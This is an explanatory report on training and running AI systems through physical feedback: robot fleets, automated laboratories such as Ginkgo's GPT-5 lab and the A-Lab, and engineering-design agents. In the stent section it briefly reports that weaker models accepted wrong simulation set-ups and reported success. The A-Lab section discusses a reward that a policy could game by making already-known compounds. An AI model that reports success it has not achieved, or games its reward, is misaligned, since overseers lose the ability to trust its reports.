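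Fleets can scale better when all the robots practise for the same policy. Extra robots collecting data for a fixed training method have little to coordinate, whereas ENPIRE's agents were also searching for the method. *SOP* (2026) used one, two and four robots to improve a single VLA and found that training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. The runs used at most four robots and lasted at most three hours, so they don't show what would happen with a much larger fleet. In ENPIRE, faster language models could reduce the robots' idle time, and agents could queue several experiments before reading the results.

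### New objects, tasks and robots

Humanoid's tests give the clearest evidence that practice on one object helps with others. The handover policy practised only on water bottles, where its throughput rose by 85%. Throughput also rose by 40% on snack cans, which have a similar shape, and by 13% on small soft bags. The starting policy had seen these objects in demonstrations, so practice improved an existing skill rather than creating a new one. In the ring-moving task, the robot practised only picking up the rings, but it could still place them on the conveyor at the new speed.

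The method is most of what carries over between tasks. Humanoid used the same settings for totes as for its other tasks, but it still needed another four days of practice. ENPIRE's agents carried over more specific lessons. After the pin-insertion work, they summarized what they had learned, and the team gave the summary, but not the earlier data or trained policies, to agents starting on graphics cards. Those agents reached a high success rate, but this is a single example and the two tasks are similar.

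There is less evidence that learning transfers between different robots; ENPIRE's stations, for example, were identical. Human corrections may also be less useful on more complex machines. *ROVE* (2026), which studied humanoid robots with fingered hands, warns that the operator's position often doesn't match the robot's when the operator takes over, so the corrections include awkward movements. It treats the corrections as data of mixed quality, while RECAP assumes that they are all good. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data and adapt its models to their own robots. A general model can therefore give a new robot a head start, but customers may still have to record data on it.

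### The work left for people

RECAP still needs people to label results, make corrections and reset the scene. The RL token method also needs someone to decide when the small network should take over from the large one, although the large model can learn to make this choice at the end of training. Humanoid plans to learn from supervisors' interventions at customers' sites by treating each one as a sign that the policy had failed, so its training would still depend on supervisors.

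ENPIRE moves most of the human work to the start, and one set-up can serve every robot in the fleet. People choose the task, record the examples and check that the reset and verifier work. They also keep the machines running, and the paper's acknowledgements list five people who operated the fleet. Some tasks use up materials, such as cutting zip ties, where each attempt needs a new tie.

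## What have automated laboratories achieved?

Automated laboratories in chemistry, biology and materials science divide the work between people and machines much as ENPIRE did. Researchers choose a goal and equip the laboratory, and a cycle of four steps then runs with little help:

1. A model proposes a batch of experiments, such as mixtures to test.
2. Robots measure out the ingredients, combine them, and heat or incubate the samples.
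3. Instruments measure the products, and software converts the readings into results, such as the amount of protein in each sample.
4. The model uses the results to choose the next batch.

Most published systems run this cycle as an experiment loop. The battery-charging search worked this way, and so do the two best-documented cases since.

### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and Ginkgo

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells. Each reaction combines DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and a mixture of salts, sugars and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate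 how much of it a reaction has made.

GPT-5 designed each experiment to fit a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the other wells held controls and known amounts of protein. Validation software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then filled the plates, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. This was an experiment loop because the results went back to GPT-5 as data files, not as rewards that changed its weights.

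Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe.

Two changes produced that saving, because

*cost per gram = cost per litre of reaction ÷ grams of protein per litre*

The published recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams. The new one yielded 3.04 grams, 27% more, at an implied cost of about $1,283 a litre, 23% less.

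GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the reduction in the reaction's cost. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amount of each in every well. That protocol used 25% lysate instead of 30%, and a little over half as much DNA. The reagents that GPT-5 varied seem to account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. However, GPT-5's mixtures did have to keep the yield high with less lysate and DNA.

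The laboratory's staff also changed the experiment after the third round, switching to a different DNA design and improving how they prepared the lysate. They then gave GPT-5 a web browser, data-analysis tools, more detailed records and the preprint describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Results jumped in the next round, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the published recipe's cheap ingredients, including ribose, before it saw the preprint. But Smith and colleagues compared its results with that recipe, not with another optimiser working on the same equipment.

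The $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that staff tested by hand. Tubes let in more oxygen than wells, and the same mixture made roughly four to ten times as much protein in them. Yield in wells was therefore a surrogate measurement, and not a very good one for choosing among the best mixtures. Of the six mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in wells (0.29 grams per litre), and the one with the highest yield in wells (0.78) was the fifth cheapest in tubes. Yields in wells varied a lot, so chance may explain part of the difference in ranking.

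Noise was a problem from the first round, when wells with the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, as GPT-5 pointed out in its laboratory notes. Staff diluted some reagents and replaced others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Even at 17%, by the earlier formula for comparing two options, four wells of each mixture can reliably detect only differences of about 34% or more. GPT-5 could instead use patterns across thousands of mixtures. In the last round, for example, mixtures with a cheap compound called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it.

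The researchers also tried to identify good designs before testing them. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each design. The best mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring, so its scores could not replace the experiments.

Incubation took up little of the six months. If every plate in a round had incubated at once, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days. The rest of the time went on filling and reading plates, preparing materials, analysing results and improving the process. Most of the delay in getting results therefore came from work around the reaction. More automation could shorten that work, whereas it could not speed up the wear on a battery.

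The paper credits eight people with preparing and loading materials and doing the manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Others wrote the robots' protocols and made the DNA and lysate. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had a basic design flaw, one caused by a unit conversion error. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and disposable supplies cost more than staff in such laboratories, whereas staff cost more for a tabletop robot with its own attendant.

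OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that its result covers one protein and one reaction system, and that people had to oversee the work. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, six reached amounts that were visible in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI paid for the study, and everyone who wrote the paper has worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo.

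### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, which are harder for robots to handle than liquids because they differ in density, hardness and how they flow. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, 2023). For each compound, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, based on similar known materials. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

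In X-ray diffraction, a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose angles and strengths depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared each pattern with those of known and predicted structures to estimate what the powder contained.

If the target made up less than half of the product, a search algorithm proposed another recipe. The algorithm was based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time, and it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed. It then avoided routes in which an early reaction left too little energy to drive the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route that left almost ten times as much energy for the last step raised the yield by about 70%. This was an experiment loop because the record of reactions grew while the algorithm and the recipe models stayed the same.

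The laboratory tried 353 recipes in 17 days. The paper originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets. Journalists and other scientists took this as a sign that machines could now discover materials by themselves.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the claimed materials, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They judged that the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known. In about two-thirds of the cases, the likely problem was disorder. The calculations had put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. The disordered version was usually a known compound. Diffraction may not distinguish the two versions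 if the elements scatter X-rays about equally.

Leeman and colleagues also objected that the software checked whether the target could explain a pattern, but not whether a mixture of known compounds explained it equally well.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in a correction to their original paper, *Author Correction* (2026). They say that "new" meant new to the laboratory's software and not necessarily new to science. They re-examined the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the new analysis. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected score is 36 of 57, or 63%, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

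The two sides now disagree less about what the A-Lab made than about what counts as success, which a reward has to define. If the A-Lab's policy had been trained with a reward for every match its software reported, the policy could have earned much of its reward by making compounds that chemists already knew. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still repeats the uncorrected result of 41 new compounds.

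According to the corrected figures, 30 of the 36 materials came from the first recipes, which drew on published work, and only six needed the search algorithm. Prior knowledge therefore accounted for most of the successes, as it did for robots that began with demonstrations.

### Jams, spills and silent errors

The A-Lab still depends on people when its work is interrupted. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder stops the work, and that the robots can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. Even so, the laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People refine the machines and decide what to study.

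*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) puts the A-Lab and a few other laboratories at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, meaning that they design, run and analyse experiments with minimal human help. It warns that faults can be dangerous, for example when a robot moves unexpectedly or spills a chemical.

In the agent-run laboratory that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, most faults are temporary, such as a lost connection to a device, and the software clears them by restarting the platform. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the system calls a person, who has to be at the machine to certify that its work surface is in order.

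Errors that don't stop the robot are worse for learning than errors that do. If a pipette draws up air instead of DNA, the well makes no protein, and the model wrongly learns that the mixture was bad. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that checks protocols and monitors liquid-handling robots for such failures, motivated by the concern that corrupted results compound as each round builds on the last. Ginkgo addressed part of this problem from the fourth round by giving GPT-5 the robots' records of dispensing errors.

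*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) concludes that self-driving laboratories fail more often because their decisions stop fitting the physical situation than because their optimiser is slightly weak. A model may propose a mixture that clogs the dispenser, or keep relying on old results after the reagents have aged. Turning a plan into physical work is also difficult. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, which uses language models to turn a scientist's request into robot instructions, could fully carry out two of five benchmark experiments on its physical robot.

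### Enough trials for a training loop?

Smith and colleagues say that their laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning. Whether it did depends on the method. Training R1-Zero, for example, used 8,192 fresh attempts in each round. The table shows how long three laboratories would need for one such round. The third, LineOne, makes and tests thin-film solar cells, and its builders estimated its throughput in 2021.

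| Laboratory | One trial | Trials per day | Time for 8,192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo with GPT-5 | A protein-making mixture | about 200 | 6 weeks |
| LineOne | A solar cell | 216 per workday | 38 workdays |
| A-Lab in 2023 | A recipe for a powder | 21 | 13 months |

At Ginkgo's rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take about 73 years. A laboratory would need to be hundreds of times larger to use GRPO in the same way. But robots have learned single skills from fewer than 1,000 attempts, using demonstrations and algorithms that reuse old trials. Thirty-six thousand measured mixtures could be plenty for such a method if it starts from a model already trained on some biochemistry, though Smith and colleagues did not test this.

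### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by Liam Fedus and the physicist Ekin Dogus Cubuk, is the clearest attempt to close a training loop through a laboratory. Cubuk led materials research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the A-Lab paper. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), he says that theory and simulations are not enough for solid-state physics, and that he found it difficult to build a laboratory inside a large software company. Periodic raised $300 million in its first funding round, according to 机器之心, and built its laboratory in Menlo Park, California.

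One of Periodic's goals is a new superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) gives the most concrete account of how training might work. Rohan Pandey, who works at Periodic, suggests first training a language model on a very large body of condensed-matter physics, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for proposing materials with higher critical temperatures. A simulation would score some proposals quickly, and robots would make and measure others to find their actual critical temperatures.

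This would be a training loop, and it is the plan investors and interviewers usually describe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* mentions a second start-up, Radical AI, which has a similar approach and a US Air Force contract to develop alloys for hypersonic aircraft.

In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. The company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, and it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark for that task. The choice of task makes sense after the A-Lab dispute, since Leeman and colleagues had named the automated reading of diffraction data as one of the main obstacles for such laboratories.

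Reading a pattern is much closer to a software task than making a material is. Once an instrument has recorded the pattern, a model can attempt to interpret it 64 times using only computation, and each attempt starts from identical data. Rewarding a model for critical temperature would require making a new sample for every proposal that the simulation couldn't settle. Neon therefore shows that laboratory data can make a language model better at interpreting measurements, but not that a model can learn to propose better materials from rewards for how they turn out.

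BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) calls Neon the only large example it found of this kind of training on science tasks, and notes that Periodic tested the model only on diffraction. BenchFlow, a company that builds training tasks, did not use a laboratory. It had physicists write research tasks that a computer can grade, then trained an open model with 320 billion parameters on them using reinforcement learning. On BenchFlow's own benchmark of physics projects, the trained model solved four of 56 tasks, or 7.1%, compared with 1.5% for the original model. On a benchmark covering several sciences, it scored 10.0%, compared with 4.8%. Both gains involve few tasks, and most of the comparisons used different set-ups for the two models. The results still suggest that training on computational science carries over to some extent, and each trial costs the same as a software trial.

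Collecting useful laboratory data has proved difficult. Fedus says that a result means little without the hypothesis behind it and a record of how the scientists ran the experiment. Periodic first asked its scientists to wear cameras while they worked. They disliked this, so the company moved to voice recordings and uploaded laboratory notes.

### Is physics as easy to check as code?

Pandey argues that reinforcement learning works on any problem where checking an answer is easier than producing one. He writes that "Verifiability makes physics as hill-climbable as math or coding," since an experiment can check a physical prediction. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Periodic, argues similarly in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that making a predicted material shows "definitively" whether the prediction was right.

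The A-Lab's measured success took two rounds of outside scrutiny to interpret, and its failures can be even less clear. Only 30% of its recipes produced their targets, but 63% of the targets eventually formed, so most failed recipes were poor evidence that a compound couldn't exist. Of the 17 compounds the laboratory failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Two more compounds formed when people reground some failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures. In three other cases, the researchers suspect that the stability calculation was wrong.

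Judging a material also takes several trials. The A-Lab tried about six recipes for each target and processed roughly three targets a day. A GRPO group of 16 proposals would have taken it about five days, and it would have misjudged some of them.

Zitnik and colleagues describe each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. They contrast this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check candidates at almost no cost, so a method can succeed by generating huge numbers of them. They say the evidence for closed loops in biomedical research is still often anecdotal. They want scientists to keep choosing which experiments to run, while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

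These views are easier to reconcile than they look. Pandey is right that physics has answers that don't depend on opinion, which is an advantage over tasks such as writing a good essay. Fedus makes the related point that chatbots' reward models, which learn from people's preferences, pick up style better than correctness. But answers in physics may still be expensive to obtain, and training needs a great many of them. Pandey's argument will probably hold better in some fields than in others. Answers from diffraction patterns are already almost as easy to obtain as answers in software, while a drug's effect on patients is much harder to determine.

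Fedus reported that Periodic's scientists soon had more data than they could interpret, which suggests that experiments aren't always the scarce input. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents that the staff asked it to rank them. In both places, better analysis could add value without more experiments. But there may still have been too little data for training, because a few hundred diffraction patterns can be more than a team can interpret and still be far too few for an algorithm that learns from millions of scores.

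A surplus of uninterpreted data is a reason to prefer experiment loops to training loops, at least for now, because training on a single score discards most of what a laboratory records. A training loop is worth running only if the trained model makes better proposals than the same model would if given the same results with its weights unchanged.

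## Why is engineering design harder to automate than software?

Engineers do most of their design work on computers, so a model that learns to design parts can practise more cheaply than one that learns by running a laboratory. A program can generate a shape, calculate how far it will bend and return a score before anyone makes the part. Reinforcement learning already works on scores of this kind, but they cover only some of the checks a part must pass. The rest are slow, physical or legal.

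### One bracket, from requirements to certificate

To design an aluminium bracket that holds a pump inside an airliner, people first have to agree on the requirements: the pump's weight, its vibration, the space available, the service life and the price. They may learn months later that the customer has chosen a heavier pump.

An engineer then draws the bracket in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which can check that the shape is a closed solid and doesn't overlap its neighbours. Next, a finite-element simulation divides the shape into a mesh of thousands of small blocks and calculates how each block deforms under load. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that run the whole simulation step, from cleaning up the geometry to interpreting the results. But *CAX-Agent* (2026) reports that failed meshes and calculations that never settle on an answer are common even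 for simple parts.

After that the work becomes physical. A workshop cuts a prototype, and a measuring machine compares it with the drawing. Engineers pull one bracket until it breaks and shake others to see whether they crack. Ten million load cycles at 30 a second take almost four days. Finally, the manufacturer submits its evidence to the aviation regulator, or to engineers the regulator has authorised to approve it.

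The times in this table are rough figures for a simple part.

| Step | What checks it | Time | Can a machine run the check? | Nearest step for a software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers and the customer | Days to weeks | No | Agreeing what to change |
| Geometry | CAD software | Seconds | Yes | Compiling the code |
| Simulation | Finite-element software | Minutes to hours | Mostly, but a person sets the loads | Unit tests |
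| Prototype | Measuring machine | Weeks, mostly to make the part | Partly | Building the program, in minutes |
| Test | Test rig | Days to weeks | Partly, but people mount the part | Release to a few users |
| Certification | Manufacturer and regulator | Weeks to months | No | Usually none |

A software company can release a change to 1% of its users, watch for errors and withdraw it within minutes. Users receive an exact copy of the program that passed the tests. A prototype aircraft bracket, by contrast, may be cut from a solid block even though the factory will cast the final version, so its test results apply only partly to the cast part. If a crack appears in service, airlines have to take aircraft out of use to replace the bracket.

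Some software, such as code that helps fly an airliner, also needs certification, which takes far longer than releasing a change to a website. Part of the difference between engineering design and software therefore comes from how serious a failure would be, and would remain even if brackets were as easy to copy as files.

### Training on digital scores

Chip design comes closest to ordinary programming. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and a simulator runs the description on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. This works much like a unit test, so the methods used to train coding models carry over easily. CodeV-R1, a 2025 research project, used such checks to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 68.6% of the short circuit-design problems in the VerilogEval benchmark. The simulation tests the circuit's logic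 but doesn't measure how fast the finished circuit will run or how much power it will use.

Researchers have also trained models to draw parts. *TOOLCAD* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach open models to operate CAD software, and reports that they perform about as well as proprietary ones. *RA-CAD* (2026) applies GRPO to a cycle in which the model writes CAD code, runs it, criticises the result and revises the code. Both systems aim for a shape that matches a written description, but a bracket that matches its description could still break under load.

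Deng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Agent for Closed-loop Optimization, Simulation, and Modeling Orchestration*, included simulations of parts under load in the training loop. Their system, COSMO-Agent, is a language model with 8 billion parameters and four tools, which build a part from its dimensions, run a finite-element simulation, extract the largest stress and displacement, and calculate the cost of the material. The model proposes dimensions and a material, reads the results and revises the design until it meets limits on displacement, stress and cost. The reward is 1 for meeting all three limits, 0.5 for two and 0.2 for one, with small adjustments for a readable final answer and for stopping once the model has succeeded.

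The team trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 tasks, using eight attempts per task. The parts included flanges, nuts and triangular brackets. On 200 test tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of designs that met all three limits from 26.0% to 74.5%. Without special training, Gemini 3 Flash reached 67.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 36.0%. Chance could explain the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the trained model.

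Both models also attempted 100 tasks on five kinds of part that were missing from the training data. COSMO-Agent, the smaller model, succeeded on 75% of them and Gemini on 57%. But Gemini gave a readable final answer in only 60 cases, and 57 of those designs met every limit. COSMO-Agent's lead on unfamiliar parts may therefore come more from finishing tasks reliably than from better engineering.

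The reward was easy to get wrong. In one variant, the trainers ignored the record of the attempt and simulated only the final answer. The model then used its tools much less, tended to guess, and had a success rate of 36.0%.

Simulation made this training affordable. One pass through the tasks involves 160,000 attempts, and a trained model simulates about 1.7 designs per attempt, or roughly 270,000 simulations in total. Making and testing that many parts at $100 each would cost $27 million. Deng and colleagues built none of the parts and simulated only single pieces under a steady load. Most of the limits on displacement and cost were 5 to 10% below the values for a known design. The model learned to adjust the dimensions of familiar shapes, which is useful but a small part of an engineer's job.

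### A rocket that lands within 12 metres

In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) gave language models a larger design problem. They had to choose a model rocket's motor, body, fins, parachutes and launch angle, and the RocketPy simulator then calculated the flight. One task was to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), and the other was to land on a target about 5.65 kilometres away. Simonds trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared it with general-purpose models and one person with several years of university rocketry experience.

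| Best score out of 100 | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Human expert | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 95.6 |

The trained model's best rocket landed 12 metres from the target in simulation, but the model had far more attempts than the expert. Training took 50 steps of 64 designs for the altitude task and 84 steps for the landing task, or about 3,200 and 5,400 simulated flights. The expert had ten attempts at each task and reached the top altitude score on the fifth. If every flight had required a real rocket, using the expert would have been much cheaper.

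Nobody flew these rockets. RocketPy has predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2%, but where a rocket lands depends on the wind. If a rocket spends five minutes under its parachutes, an error of 0.1 metres per second in the assumed wind speed moves the landing point by 30 metres, more than twice the miss distance in simulation.

The general-purpose models in this study improved when they read the simulation results but did not reach the expert's level. They date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models use such feedback much better.

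### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known use of reinforcement learning in engineering design has led to physical products. In 2021, Google researchers described a method, later named AlphaChip, for placing a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. The policy places one block at a time. After the last one, software calculates a proxy cost from estimated wire length, component density and wiring congestion, and the reward is the negative of this cost. Because the policy gets only one reward for the whole sequence, it learns slowly, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists low sample efficiency among the method's weaknesses. The paper proposes learning a reward from expert layouts instead.

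The Google team reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human designers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and found that older methods did better. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) argues that these critics departed from the published method by, among other things, skipping the pre-training on earlier chip designs, using far less computing power, stopping training too early and testing on outdated chip technology.

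The San Diego group then repeated the work with those objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; latest results from 2025) used Google's released pre-trained model, raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, doubled the training length and added chips in newer technology. Pre-training helped on one large design where training from scratch had failed, but human layouts and simulated annealing still did better with far less computation. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes, keeps the improvements and accepts some worse results early on to avoid getting stuck.

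For training in general, their test of the proxy cost matters more than the ranking. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor that already had good proxy scores and completed the wiring of each with commercial software. They then measured how well the proxy ranked the finished designs. From their correlations, one can work out how often the layout with the better proxy score was also better on the final measure, where guessing would give 50%:

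- total length of wire: 70%
- power use: 66%
- the slowest signal's delay: 53%

So among good layouts, the proxy barely predicted whether the chip would meet its timing. The surrogate in the battery search was similarly poor at prediction among its top candidates.

Google has some physical evidence for its account. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the company has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips and for its Axion processors. These chips work, so the layouts were good enough to manufacture. But we can't tell from them whether another method would have done worse, because Google hasn't published a comparison on the same chips with all the data and code. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction as of November 2025. On public evidence, the San Diego group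 has the stronger case about quality, though Google has shown that the method is usable.

### What the scores leave out

Commercial software can estimate most of a chip layout's final properties, but a digital score like COSMO-Agent's omits several things an experienced engineer would check on the bracket.

Manufacturing limits the shapes a design can use. A rotating cutter can't make a perfectly sharp inside corner, and a deep, narrow pocket may need a tool so long that it bends. Software can check designs for many of these limits, so a trainer could add those checks to the reward.

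Every dimension of a manufactured part varies within some tolerance. If four parts in a row can each be 0.1 millimetres too long or too short, the last hole can be 0.4 millimetres out of place, and the bolt may not fit. A simulation usually tests only the exact dimensions in the drawing, so it can miss this problem.

A bracket that easily carries a steady load can crack from fatigue after years of vibration. In many metals, a small rise in stress shortens fatigue life a lot. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, a 10% rise in stress shortens it by 38%. A reward that favors cheaper designs and gives no credit for spare strength pushes the policy towards this kind of failure.

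A design must leave room for a mechanic's spanner during assembly and use an alloy that a supplier can deliver on time. Information about these constraints is often in people's heads or in private databases.

Generative tools can produce plausible shapes that break hidden constraints such as fatigue life, and faster design increases the chance that a company ships one. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025), a report for the MIT Mobility Initiative based on interviews with engineers and company leaders, calls this a verification gap. It recommends running independent checks automatically and recording every assumption. This works for constraints that someone has written down.

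Conflicting requirements are harder to turn into a check, because there may be no correct answer until somebody chooses one. Simonds had to settle such a conflict by weighting the requirements. In the altitude task, accuracy counted for 50% of the score and cost for 15%. Under the formula, saving $100 made up for missing the target altitude by 91 metres. He based the weights loosely on student competitions, and a customer with different priorities would need a different rocket. Grosser expects engineers to spend more of their time on this kind of judgement as generating designs becomes easier.

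### A thousand aircraft designs

Coding models had an enormous amount of public code to learn from before reinforcement learning began, but nothing comparable exists for machines. Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus who now runs the start-up P-1 AI, estimates in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres* that there have been perhaps a thousand aircraft designs since the birth of aviation. A model that could predict the effect of enlarging an A320's wing would ideally learn from millions of designs. Manufacturers also keep their designs private and store them in incompatible forms.

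Public collections of CAD models contain up to around a million shapes, but they mostly record only geometry. A shape without its loads, material, price and test results is like a program without its tests, and nobody can tell from it why the engineer made a wall 4 millimetres thick. Records of failed designs are even rarer, and failures are also rare in the materials literature.

P-1 AI generates artificial designs and calculates their performance from physics, taking into account which components suppliers sell. The space of possible designs is too large to cover evenly, so the company samples densely around designs that industry already uses and sparsely at the extremes, where a bad design can still teach the model why engineers avoid that region. It began with home air conditioners, then moved to data-centre cooling systems, which have about a thousand unique parts, compared with about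 a million in an airliner. Eremenko hoped to increase complexity tenfold each year.

A model can't learn from synthetic designs about anything the physics software omits, such as a leaking seal. Eremenko expects synthetic data to bring a model to the level of an entry-level engineer, after which it would learn from a customer's private records, including those of quality failures. Further progress therefore depends on whether manufacturers agree to share these records. P-1 AI also needs a separate set of training data for each type of product, so it has to start again, at least in part, for each one.

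### How well do current models design parts?

Benchmarks from 2026 show design lagging behind coding. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) asked coding agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to create parts, then used simulation to check the parts against physical requirements. In the main test of first attempts, no part met all its requirements, and the best set-up met only about 20% of them on average. With feedback from the longest series of simulations and revisions, GPT-5.5's average rose from 38.8% to 60.5%, and 9 of 50 parts met all their requirements.

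By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, resolved about 81% of the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, in late 2025. The two figures come from tasks of unequal difficulty, but the same models were clearly much more capable in software, where they had also had far more training.

Newer models have narrowed the gap on at least some problems. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the design of a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a surgeon expands inside an artery. Expansion strains the bends of the mesh most. The model could change about 1,650 values in the CAD description, but had only 15 simulations of about two hours each. After each round it read the detailed results, wrote code to analyse them and proposed up to three new designs.

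The model's weights stayed the same, so this was an experiment loop. The loop lowered a measure of high strain in the bends by 32%, for $19 of model use, while keeping the stent within limits on width, shortening and metal. Tosca, an established industrial optimiser, improved the original by about a tenth with the same number of simulations and then stopped. To test whether the model was using the results, the team shuffled them between bends. The model then aimed its changes at the wrong places, which suggests it relied on the data as well as on prior knowledge.

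The two-hour simulation was itself a surrogate, since it covered only the stent's expansion. The team also ran one earlier design through an independent, more detailed simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and modelled damage, and took 17 to 39 hours per run. It showed a 14% improvement for this design, compared with 25% in the quick simulation. The team hasn't reported making the stent.

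People still had to write the simulation's set-up, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. They also had to define which features of the stent could change. On a much simpler problem with only four values to choose, a good conventional optimiser was competitive with the language models.

Slow simulations also limit training. At two hours each, the 270,000 simulations in one pass of COSMO-Agent's training would take 62 years if run one at a time. Running them in parallel requires a licence for each copy of the commercial solver. Starostina and colleagues shared their licences with coworkers, so they ran most of their simulations one at a time. For now, an experiment loop that needs 15 simulations is the practical choice.

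General-purpose coding agents may soon do more of the work of setting up simulations. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) notes that these agents can already work over many turns and repair their own errors, so developers no longer need to build those abilities specially for engineering. Running a simulation may therefore become as routine as running a test suite, but the results will still only approximate how the physical design behaves.

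### Prototype cycles for chips and aircraft

Chip companies do an unusual amount of their design work in software, but they still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Engineers send the finished layout for manufacture in a step called tape-out. At the most advanced processes, a set of masks, the stencils that print the chip's layers, costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips come back after three months or more. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens, only 14% of custom-chip projects reached production without another fabrication run. Two or three attempts can take a year, so companies simulate designs extensively before tape-out.

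OpenAI and its partner Broadcom took OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) calls unusually fast for an advanced chip. OpenAI says its own models sped up the work, but it hasn't published how much time they saved. When the companies announced the chip in June 2026, engineers were already running AI models on it in the laboratory. Deployment was to start by the end of the year, so the remaining steps would still take around six months.

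Aircraft cycles are longer and cost more. To certify the A350, Airbus flew five test aircraft, each worth well over $100 million, for about 2,600 hours between the first flight in June 2013 and approval in September 2014. A jet-engine maker has to show that the casing will hold if a fan blade breaks off at full speed, normally by releasing a blade inside a running engine. One such trial can destroy an engine worth tens of millions of dollars, so nobody would use it to explore designs.

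### The minimum that certification sets

Better design tools can shorten development in two ways, by producing each design faster and by needing fewer rounds of prototypes. A rough formula is

*total time = rounds × (design + build + test) + certification*

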